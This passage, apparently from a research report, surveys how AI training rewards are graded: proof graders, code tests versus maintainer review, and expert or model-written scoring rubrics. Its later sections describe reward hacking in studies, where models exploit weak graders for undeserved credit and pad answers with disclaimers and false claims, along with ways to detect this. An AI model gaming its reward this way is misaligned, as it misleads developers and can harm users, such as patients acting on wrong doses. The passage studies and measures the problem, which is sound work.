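Other researchers have measured how well AI models that weren't trained to grade proofs match mathematicians' grades. Luong and colleagues built IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 proofs graded by experts. A model receives only the problem and the proof, and must classify the proof as correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect. The four categories are roughly equal in size, so guessing would score about 25%. The best of the five models tested, OpenAI's o3, scored 54.0%.

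The same paper also reports a much better result for an AI grader that had a reference solution and marking guidelines. Its average scores for 14 models had a correlation of 0.93 with the experts' averages on the harder problems. The extra material helped, and averaging over 30 problems hid many individual mistakes. Such averages are good enough for ranking models, but training rewards each proof separately, and on single proofs the grader sometimes missed major logical errors or marked down correct solutions that took an unusual approach. A proof-writing model trained on its scores would learn to avoid unusual approaches, including good ones.

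Newer models have not closed the gap. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs. Two experts graded each one from 0 to 7. Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a six-point disagreement counts 36 times as much as a one-point disagreement.

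| Who graded | Agreement (quadratic weighted kappa) |
|---|---|
| Two experts with each other | 0.76 |
| AI graders with a reference solution and marking scheme | below 0.70 |
| AI graders with neither | at most 0.53 |

Those AI figures are for standard ways of prompting a model. A more elaborate method, in which the model writes an argument for each possible grade and then judges the arguments, raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement from 0.45 to 0.63. With the marking scheme and a vote over 16 attempts, Gemini 3 Pro overgraded proofs by an average of 1.4 points and Kimi K2.5 by 2.2, so both would reward flawed work. The sample is small, and errors that people plant may differ from those a model makes. The study also didn't test the strongest models of late 2026.

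Unlike competition problems, new theorems don't come with reference solutions, so results obtained without such solutions are closer to what a developer would face in research mathematics. Human graders also struggle there. For *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proofs, several mathematicians graded answers to the same 18 questions. In 144 comparisons, they agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was faulty. In some cases, a grader marked a proof wrong because it cited a theorem the grader didn't know, even though the theorem existed and applied. A model trained on such grades could learn to avoid citing obscure but useful results.

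### Code that passes its tests and still gets rejected

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which proposed changes to merge into its official code. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers to review changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes, according to The Decoder. They would have refused to merge roughly half of those that passed the benchmark's tests. LeadDev reports that the proportion ranged from half to two-thirds depending on the model.

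Maintainers are inconsistent too, and sometimes reject good work. METR therefore included human-written changes as a baseline and adjusted the AI's acceptance rate against it. For example, if maintainers accepted 80% of the human changes and 40% of the AI changes that passed, the AI's adjusted rate would be 50%. METR's finding of roughly half already includes this kind of adjustment, so overly strict maintainers can't account for it.

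On this estimate, a model that scores 60% on the benchmark has written acceptable changes for only about 30% of the problems. The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise. METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the agents could do. The agents also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the figure is probably too pessimistic for current models. daily.dev's summary of the study mentions weaker evidence that maintainers' verdicts improved more slowly than test scores did.

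The maintainers' objections included poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failures in the main function of the change. More generally, a model can pass its tests with code that:

- gives wrong results on inputs no test tries, like the median function above
- breaks another part of the program that has no test of its own
- duplicates something the project already has, or ignores its conventions
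- works today but is so tangled that the next programmer can't safely change it

Tests also reject good code. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, not to define every acceptable solution. If a test expects an exact error message that the problem description never mentions, a correct solution with different wording fails. Epoch AI once estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were faulty.

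Wrongly accepting bad work can do more harm in training than wrongly rejecting good work, as in the experiments with sabotaged arithmetic checkers. When tests are missing, tangled code earns the same reward as clean code, so nothing pushes the model towards the version a maintainer would accept. If tangled code is also slightly more likely to pass, perhaps because it handles each tested case separately, training favours it.

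### Where experts still have to look, and how often

For formal proofs, an expert must read each theorem and any new definitions it uses, but only once, however many proofs the model attempts. This is far less work than grading every attempt, but she can't safely skip it on hard problems. Faulty theorems tend to make up a large share of a model's successes on those problems, much as faulty answer keys tend to account for a large share of a strong model's failures. If 20 of 1,000 theorems contain a slip that makes them trivial, and the model proves only 2% of the rest, about half of its successes are on faulty theorems. A developer with little expert time should start with any supposedly hard theorem that the model proved quickly.

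For questions with a final answer, an expert needs to check the answer key once, before training. If the developer cares about the reasoning as well as the answer, the expert should also read a sample of the model's full solutions now and then.

Training on proofs written in ordinary language requires experts in every round, because the proof-writing model's mistakes change as it adapts to the grader. DeepSeek's procedure either discarded proofs that its graders couldn't settle or sent them to mathematicians. It makes sense to also send mathematicians some of the proofs that every grader passed, since those would include any with a flaw that the graders always miss.

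A maintainer still has to review every code change that goes into an important project, but for training, a random sample from each round may be enough. If she reviews 100 changes that passed the tests and would merge 50 of them, the share she would merge among all passing changes is probably between 40% and 60%. When she rejects many changes for the same reason, such as damage to unrelated code, the developer can often write a new test for it. Tangled code is harder to test for, so the reward for avoiding it has to come from her judgement or from a model trained to imitate it.

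## Turning expert judgement into scoring rubrics

A maintainer who rejects a tangled code change has judged only that change. If she lists what an acceptable change must contain, an AI grader can apply her list to every change the model produces. AI developers do the same in law, medicine and finance, asking experts what a good answer must contain, not just which of two answers is better.

A comparison records which response an expert prefers, but not why. If lawyers prefer the longer of two memos because it mentions a time limit for suing, a reward model trained on their choices may learn to reward length. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models tend to pick up superficial features such as this, and that they also need many comparisons. A criterion such as "states the time limit" records the expert's reason directly, so less has to be inferred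 from her choices.

A rubric can be worth the time it takes to write because it can be used to grade every answer to its question. In *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), experts spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, including the time to write the question and grade three answers.

Rubrics can also help where an answer key exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes rubrics that penalise bad reasoning in mathematical solutions that reach the right final answer.

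### From criteria to a reward

Experts give each desired criterion a positive weight and each fault a negative one. An AI grader then marks every criterion as present or absent. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of legal and financial questions, give this formula for combining the marks:

reward = (weights of desired criteria met + absolute weights of faults avoided) / (sum of all absolute weights)

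Suppose a lawyer writes three desired criteria and one fault for a memo on an employment dispute:

| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the governing statute | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Applies it to the client's facts | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Gives the filing deadline | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cites a case that does not exist | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| Reward | | 8/14 = 0.57 | 9/14 = 0.64 |

Memo A contains more useful law but loses because it invents a case. That result depends entirely on the weights. If the lawyer had given the invented case a weight of −3, the memos would tie at 8/13, and at −2 memo A would win 8/12 to 7/12. She may be certain that inventing a case is worse than omitting a deadline but have no firm view on whether the invented case should have a weight of −2 or −4.

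A blank page scores 4/14 under this formula because it avoids the fault. PRBench's headline scores use HealthBench's formula instead, which subtracts the weights of any faults committed and divides by the total weight of the desired items alone. Memo A then scores (5 + 3 − 4)/10 = 0.4, memo B 0.5 and the blank page 0. The two formulas are often equivalent for training, because crediting each answer relative to others for the same prompt cancels their difference in scale. The choice matters when a developer averages scores over prompts with different rubrics.

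### Criteria written by experts

PRBench has 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria, written by 182 professionals. All the lawyers had law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. Each expert wrote a question of the kind they or their clients would ask, then 10 to 30 criteria for scoring answers to it.

Akyürek and colleagues required each criterion to be correct, to test one thing, and to contain everything a grader needs to apply it. Most readers also had to be able to agree on whether an answer met it. Together, the criteria had to cover everything in a perfect answer without overlapping, so that a model wouldn't lose marks twice for one mistake. The expert gave each criterion a weight between −10 and 10 by first choosing one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number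 within that level.

These rules are hard to follow. For example, one question is about how a bank can keep enough liquid assets during a market shock without being forced to sell. Its rubric has a criterion that gives 10 points only if the answer states all four listed follow-up steps, so an answer with three of them scores zero, the same as an answer with none.

A second expert reviewed and edited each rubric. Independent experts later judged whether each criterion was accurate, relevant and well constructed, and accepted 93.9% of the criteria. This is good evidence that these criteria were sound, but it gives little indication of whether any were missing. Careful wording also didn't remove all disagreement about the answers. When two experts applied the same rubrics to answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, they agreed with a kappa of only 0.589.

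The experts in ProfBench agreed much more, with a kappa of 0.912. Its 80 tasks are requests for long reports in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, and many of its criteria name a specific statement the report should contain. For example, a memo about a vaccine fund should say that breaching the fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. Looking for a statement like that takes less judgement than deciding whether a lawyer has explained a concept adequately. This may explain the higher agreement, but the two benchmarks also used different experts and tasks.

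Wang and colleagues banned language models at every stage and made experts justify each criterion in writing. Reviewers still marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement, so a developer who skipped this review to save money would be training on many criteria that needed more work.

### Criteria written by models

Gunjal and colleagues had models write the rubrics instead, using a reference answer for each question. GPT-4o wrote them for about 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini for about 20,000 science questions. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer puts a full correction at 780 units but recommends about 150 for safety. The rubric gives 5 points for using the formula, 5 for recommending about 150 units, and 4 for explaining why a partial correction is safer. If the reference answer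 had recommended a dangerous dose, the rubric would presumably have given points for it.

Models can also copy mistakes from the question into the rubric. One chemistry question is about how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers". Its rubric gives 4 points for explaining how immulcifiers work. A chemist would probably have corrected the word, and might have given credit to an answer that did.

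To test different rewards, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. These prompts already had physician-written rubrics, which allowed a direct comparison with model-written ones:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| AI grader's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare against | 31.7% |
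| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics helped, but so did the reference answer. Simply showing it to the grader produced about two-thirds of the gain from the first row to the last. The rubric results also come from a version that doesn't use a formula. The grader read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than adding up fixed weights. (GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in training, and in the main experiments it graded the HealthBench test too, so some of the improvement there may come from learning its preferences.)

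Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, produced about 110,000 rubrics without any human authors. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, each draft criteria using a reference response, and another step merges the drafts. A model then examines two of the highest-scoring answers and adds criteria for whatever makes them exceptional. Without this last step, good models would meet nearly every criterion and have little left to learn from. Rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote alone, in one step, led to a HealthBench score of 60.9, compared with 66.2 for the full procedure.

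The headline result is larger. Qwen3-14B-Base rose from 22.8 to 69.3 on HealthBench after Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on high-scoring GPT-5.1 answers and then trained it by reinforcement learning with gpt-oss-120B as the grader. The official chat version of the same model, which scores 46.7, is a fairer baseline because the base model has not yet learned to follow instructions.

The trained model also beat GPT-5, which scored 67.2. A model this small is unlikely to know more medicine than GPT-5. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions with an answer key, the version trained for science scored 58.5% and GPT-5 scored 85.7%. More likely, the small model became very good at including the things that usually earn points on health rubrics. Some of that is useful to patients, but we can't tell how much from the score.

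Negative criteria, which penalize faults in a response, helped neither team's model. Removing them from the rubrics made no difference to Gunjal and colleagues' model, and adding them lowered Li and colleagues' HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to graders, which often misjudge negative criteria. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model writing a rubric has trouble predicting which mistakes another model will make, which an experienced clinician may do better.

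### Reusing and revising criteria

Many criteria written for one conversation express a principle that applies to others. For example, rules against inventing a laboratory result or a symptom both require sticking to the evidence. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, grouped physicians' HealthBench criteria by meaning and reduced them to 29 general ones. Two experts checked 500 of the groupings over several weeks.

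A general criterion can be badly wrong for a particular patient. One of the 29 criteria is that the answer should provide a combination therapy, and another is that it should use a standard format for clinical notes. A model therefore rates how relevant each criterion is to the prompt and keeps an average of 11.5 per prompt. Qwen3-8B scored 0.345 on physicians' own rubrics for tasks involving health data with this filter, and 0.051 without it. It scored 0.321 when GPT-4.1 wrote rubrics for each prompt instead, and 0.278 with a single instruction-following criterion.

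The 29 criteria took little work to make because HealthBench already existed. According to Yang and colleagues, 262 physicians had contributed to it over 11 months. In a field without a similar collection of criteria, someone would first have to write one.

Rubrics also go out of date during training because the model starts to produce answers that the expert didn't anticipate. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chemistry question about testing for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. An answer that says this still gets full marks if it adds irrelevant detail, and gets nothing extra if it usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

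Their method adds criteria as training proceeds. For each prompt, o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers, each with one from the current model and one from an earlier version. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, turns them into new criteria and removes duplicates, leaving about eight. GPT-4.1-mini then grades the answers on the longer list. Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct this way and compared it with several alternatives:

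| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval win rate | The same, adjusted for length | Score on expert science rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.0% | 28.2% | 33.6 |
| AI grader's rating | 42.2% | 26.9% | 36.7 |
| Model-written rubrics | 39.5% | 28.2% | 37.1 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 39.2 |
| Human-written rubrics, revised in training | 55.0% | 30.4% | 41.5 |

AlpacaEval is a test of general instructions in which an AI grader compares the model's answer with another model's. The revised rubrics raised the win rate by 25 points, but by only 2.2 points after adjusting for length, and the fixed human-written rubrics gained nothing at all. Most of the apparent progress on this test therefore seems to come from longer answers. The gains on the expert questions are smaller but not so easy to dismiss, because each of those rubrics contains specific scientific criteria.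 (A longer answer can still meet more of them by accident.)

Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the gap between the model's actual training step and the ideal one is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding correct criteria with the right weights therefore lowers the upper limit on this gap. The proof assumes that an answer's true quality is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, and in practice no expert checks the criteria that o3-mini adds.

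### Whether an expert has to write the rubric

Human-written rubrics beat model-written ones on seven of Rezaei and colleagues' nine measures. Gunjal and colleagues found model-written rubrics slightly ahead when the model had a reference answer, but a lead of 1.1 points on 1,000 prompts is too small to show that the model writes better rubrics. The drop from 35.9% to 32.0% without the reference answer is more important. Much of the expertise in that experiment seems to have come from the reference, which the model broke into criteria.

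Drawing criteria from a good answer that an expert has already written takes little extra work, but it is less useful once the model writes better answers than she does. Under a criterion like "recommends about 150 units", an answer that departs from hers for a good reason loses marks, which is the same problem that demonstrations have. A physician who writes criteria directly can at least accept several doses, or require a justification for whichever dose the answer recommends.

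*RubricArmor* (2026) describes two flaws in model-written rubrics that let bad answers pass. Some rubrics omit an essential criterion, so a factual error goes unchecked. Others state the right criterion too loosely, so a wrong answer meets it. Detail seems to matter in human-written rubrics too. *RubricRAG* (2026) tested these at different levels of detail and found that rubrics written for the specific question better distinguished good responses from bad ones.

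All the models trained in these experiments were small, and much stronger models usually wrote their rubrics. GPT-4o can easily list things that a 7-billion-parameter model leaves out. A company training the best model available has no stronger model to write the rubrics, and these results don't show how well the method would work in that case. It may still work to some extent, since listing what an answer needs can be easier than writing it, but the model would have the same blind spots in both tasks.

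### What experts cannot put into criteria

An experienced lawyer may recognise a weak memo before she can explain what is wrong with it. Philosophers use the term "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that people can use but struggle to put into words. If much of a lawyer's skill is tacit, even a rubric she writes carefully will leave that part out.

*Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) argues that adding up separate scores can't recover a judgement of the whole, because quality depends on how the parts fit together. A treatment plan might name a suitable drug and a plausible dose, but the dose might be right only for a different drug. The expert can add a criterion for that combination, but a rubric with 20 criteria has 190 possible pairs, and she will write criteria only for the few she thinks of.

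In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers from a single pool judge AI answers to 30 legal tasks, either by scoring them on an expert-written rubric or by choosing between two answers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three answers for each task, with prompts designed to produce three levels of quality. The researchers measured how well each method recovered the intended order, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the right order, −1 for the reverse and about 0 on average for random guessing. Comparisons scored 0.908 and rubrics 0.150, and the comparisons took less than half the time.

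The two methods differed much less on individual verdicts, where comparisons favoured the intended answer 67% of the time and rubric scores 54%. Each pair of answers had about 17 comparisons, which is enough to rank the answers almost perfectly at a 67% success rate. The lawyers also gave each answer about 17 rubric scores, but a method that is right 54% of the time needs far more.

This result is striking, but its significance depends on what the prompts changed. An attorney with over 30 years' experience thought the differences resembled those in junior lawyers' work. But if the better answers were mainly better organised, people could notice that in a quick comparison, while a rubric about legal substance would correctly give better and worse answers similar scores. The rubrics also date from 2024, so a much newer model may have met most of the criteria even in its worst answers. The study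 is therefore better evidence against these rubrics than against rubrics in general.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of people's shared preferences can be put into words. The study collected 2.8 million texts with real-world verdicts, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or readers upvoted a story. One model predicted the verdicts using written criteria and automatic checks, and another could also learn directly from the texts. The difference in how well they predicted the verdicts shows how much the criteria missed. By this measure, criteria could express at least 85% of the preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61–85% in humour, creative writing and peer review.

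Programs found the criteria and may have missed some, so Spangher and colleagues estimated the value of the missing ones with a method ecologists use to count animals they haven't caught. If 10% of the criteria proposed in the last round of searching are new, and that round improved predictions by 0.9 points, the undiscovered criteria are worth about 0.9 × 0.1/0.9 = 0.1 points, plus an allowance for rare but valuable ones. The researchers still don't claim that the remaining gap is tacit knowledge. The legal figure also needs care because it comes from verdicts, such as whether an examiner granted a patent, which are quite different from a partner's opinion of a memo.

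They also found that the more they emphasised the written criteria in a model of people's preferences, the less it captured the preferences that the criteria left out. If rubric training works the same way, a model could improve on every criterion while its answers got worse in ways that experts notice but never wrote down.

The opposing case is that experts can state far more than they do when asked for principles. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes several hundred hours of interviews in which experts judged AI outputs and explained what they had noticed and what would have changed their minds. A small team turned the answers into written standards, which mostly different experts then applied to AI-written news. Agreement was between 0.69 and 0.83 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. Forum AI, which produced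 the paper, builds evaluations this way and has an interest in the result. A written rule can also raise agreement just by settling a question, as a rule about disclaimers would have done for the psychiatrists who disagreed about chatbots.

Goldfarb and colleagues also cite research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, which found that simple explicit rules often predict outcomes better than clinicians' unstructured judgement. The part of a judgement that an expert can't explain may be bias as well as skill. A lawyer who prefers one memo without knowing why may have sensed a weak argument in the other, or she may just like the layout. Comparisons preserve the skill and bias that rubrics tend to leave out, so which method does more harm depends on how good her intuition is. Intuition is most reliable when people get regular feedback on their judgements, but a lawyer may wait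 years to learn whether a clause holds up in court.

A developer can combine the two methods. Experts compare pairs of answers that the rubric scores equally, and if they consistently prefer one, the developer asks them why. Any reason they give becomes a new criterion, much as in Rezaei and colleagues' method but with an expert in place of o3-mini. If they can't explain the preference, the developer can train a reward model on those comparisons, check that it isn't just rewarding length or layout, and then add its score to the rubric score with a small weight.

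## How models game rubric rewards

When an AI grader applies a rubric during training, a model can raise its score by writing answers that the grader passes by mistake. It can also add whatever the criteria mention and neglect everything they leave out. Both are forms of reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it is supposed to track stays the same or falls.

The score goes up either way, so a developer can't tell from it what went wrong, or whether anything did. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, presents a way to measure the two problems separately.

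### Two graders and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, about 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, the collection written entirely by models. In each field, they trained the model once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with gpt-oss-120B, which is more accurate but costs much more to run. The settings were otherwise the same.

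A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the trained models' answers. Its verdicts never affected training. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini matched the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, and gpt-oss-120B matched it on 92.1% of criteria in each field.

Any difference between the training score and the panel's score comes from the grader when both scores are for the same answers on the same rubrics. If the panel reaches a different conclusion when it compares answers without seeing the rubric, that difference comes from the rubric.

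### Credit for criteria the answer does not meet

To measure grader errors, Mahmoud and colleagues tested each model on 300 prompts after every 25 training steps. They looked at the criteria that the training grader now marked as met but had not marked as met 25 steps earlier:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

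Suppose the grader newly credits a medical answer with giving the maximum dose (5 points), arranging a follow-up appointment (3 points) and warning about alcohol (2 points). All three panel members accept the credit for the dose, all three reject the credit for the follow-up, and two reject the credit for the alcohol warning. Only the unanimous rejection counts as exploitation, so the rate is 3 out of 10 points, or 30%.

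| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run graded by GPT-4o-mini, about two-thirds of the new credit was for things that no panel member could find in the answers. The panel's score for the model rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps and then fell to 0.36, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising.

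The same thing happened on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With gpt-oss-120B as the grader, the model reached 31.9% and stayed near that score.

The exploitation rate may have risen partly because the model had fewer real improvements left to make. As these run out, a growing share of the criteria that switch from "not met" to "met" will be ones on which the grader is unreliable, so the rate could climb even if the model had become no better at fooling the grader. The falling HealthBench score is therefore stronger evidence than the rising exploitation rate that the later training did harm.

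A larger model does not seem to avoid the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the model. The panel scored these higher, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

### Three recurring grader errors

Across the four main runs, the training graders gave undeserved credit 53,447 times, as judged by the panel. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation of each case, and Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the explanations into three groups. The medical examples here are invented:

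| Grader's error | Share of cases | Criterion | Answer that passes anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | Advises stopping ibuprofen and testing kidney function | "Stop taking ibuprofen." |
| Fills in something the answer leaves unsaid | 34.6% | Tells the patient to call an ambulance if the chest pain returns | "Chest pain that returns can be a sign of a heart attack." |
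| Accepts the right topic instead of the right claim | 29.4% | Gives the child's dose as 15 mg per kilogram | "The dose depends on the child's weight." |

The graders made the first kind of error even though their instructions were to pass a criterion with several parts only if the answer met every part. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as gpt-oss-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. These proportions also barely changed during training, so the model seems to have exploited the same few weaknesses more and more often rather than finding new ones.

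Experts can prevent some of these errors by making each requirement a separate criterion. In about a third of all cases, the criterion joined two requirements and the grader checked only one. If stopping ibuprofen and testing kidney function are separate criteria, an answer that mentions only ibuprofen is less likely to get credit for the kidney test too. PRBench's rule that each criterion should test one thing is therefore useful for training as well as for fair grading.

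Reward hacking is harder to study with an ordinary grader because nobody knows in advance which errors the grader will make. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in the grader. They can then see when the training reward and the true reward diverge, and compare how easily a model discovers each bias with how much it gains from it. They also tried using an AI agent to identify from the training logs when hacking starts.

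### A correct grader and an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues next compared answers from the medical model trained with gpt-oss-120B with answers from the original model. When the panel of three models used the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%.

Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

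| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happens because rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require it to avoid something, such as a false or invented claim, carried 8.6%. An expert can list the facts that belong in an answer much more easily than all the ways an answer could mislead.

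*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from RubricHub. The question is at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation common in toddlers. The rubric has 16 criteria. One requires a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, another requires two technical names for the injury to appear at least twice each, and a third requires a separate section on the upper age limit. A fourth requires a brief, direct statement of the age range, which is probably all a parent would want. But a model that gives a short answer loses most of the other points.

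The trained model behaved largely as one would expect from these incentives. The share of inclusion criteria it met, weighted by points, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

This evidence is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training. As the answers met more inclusion criteria, they tended to get longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). But many things change together during training, so the criteria may not have caused the false claims. Testing this would require training one model on these rubrics and another on rubrics that put more weight on avoiding faults, which they didn't do.

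The proportion of claims that were false had almost no correlation with inclusion criteria (−0.01). This suggests that the answers contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims, and that training hadn't made the model less knowledgeable. A patient who acts on one wrong dose in a long answer could still be harmed.

HealthBench offers a rough comparison, because its rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding faults. When the panel judged answers without the rubric, the trained model's overall rating was 0.24 points below the original's on HealthBench questions, compared with 1.02 points on RubricHub questions. The panel still preferred the original on 57% of the HealthBench prompts where both ways of judging produced a clear winner. A more balanced rubric may explain the smaller decline, but the model hadn't trained on HealthBench's rubrics, and the questions were different.

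### How accurate the panel is

The panel is made of AI models, so its verdicts can be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members' verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per field. The graded answers came from older GPT-4 models responding to other questions. The panel members agreed with the experts about as well as physicians agree with one another, scoring between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met".

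But gpt-oss-120B, the better training grader, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so it matched human judgments as accurately as the panel checking it. When all three panel members reject something it accepted, they are probably right more often than not, but some of its 15–21% exploitation rate may come from mistakes the panel members share. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5, so there is much stronger evidence that it was the weaker grader.

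The preference for the original model is less certain, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't check the panel's rubric-free judgements against experts' judgements. In the prompt for those judgements, they also told the panel to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Many doctors would agree with that standard, but it penalises the kind of answer that the rubrics encourage. Doctors who compared the two models' answers blind might prefer the original less often than the panel did, or just as often.

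### Better graders and penalties for faults

Using gpt-oss-120B instead of GPT-4o-mini as the grader cut undeserved credit to about a seventh. When the panel judged without the rubric, the drop in overall quality also shrank, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But a better grader follows the rubric more closely, including the parts that reward padding, and the trained science model still won only 37.6% of comparisons with the model it started from.

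Rubrics could instead penalise faults more heavily. Suppose an extra paragraph earns 5 points for its content but has a 30% chance of containing a false claim. If the penalty for a false claim is 10 points, the paragraph loses 3 on average, so adding it still gains 2. If the penalty is 20 points, the paragraph loses 6 on average, and leaving it out is better. But if the grader notices only half of the false claims, the average loss falls back to 3, and adding the paragraph gains 2 points again.

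Mahmoud and colleagues propose such penalties but do not test them. Criteria that penalize faults did not raise HealthBench scores in experiments by Gunjal and colleagues or by Li and colleagues. But about three-quarters of HealthBench's scoring weight rewards answers for what they include, so a model that became more careful and wrote less could have lost points while giving better answers.

### Stopping before the damage

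If a model improves at first and gets worse later, the developer can stop training before the decline. The training score won't show when to stop, because it usually keeps rising to the end. A panel of stronger graders could, but having three of the best models grade every criterion is expensive.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal, which they call the self-internalization gap. They show the model the rubric, have it write ten answers to each prompt, and then calculate how probable the model considers each word of those answers with and without the rubric in view:

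gap = average of [ln(probability without the rubric) − ln(probability with the rubric)]

Suppose the model gives a word a probability of 0.50 when it can see the rubric and 0.40 when it can't. The gap for that word is ln(0.40) − ln(0.50), or about −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap narrows to about −0.11. If the gap reached zero, seeing the rubric would make no difference, because the model's writing would already meet the rubric's criteria.

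In all four runs, this gap closely tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the gap stopped narrowing around the time the panel's score peaked. On the medical prompts, across the three model sizes, stopping training when the gap stopped narrowing left the panel's score at most 0.13% below its peak. Stopping when the training score was highest left it 0.45% to 1.81% below.

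Those savings are small, and stopping early can't make up for a poor grader. On HealthBench, the best checkpoint trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader scored 29.3%, 2.6 points below the best one trained with gpt-oss-120B.

The gap can't reveal an incomplete rubric either, because it measures how closely the model's usual answers resemble answers written to satisfy that rubric. With gpt-oss-120B as the grader, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, so a developer who relied on it alone would have seen no reason to stop. But the panel preferred the original model when judging without the rubric.

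### Rewarding a changing set of criteria

Yang and colleagues, also mostly at Scale AI, tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by randomly ignoring some of the criteria at every training step. They call this Rubric Dropout, after a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training. At each step, they score all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores are comparable.

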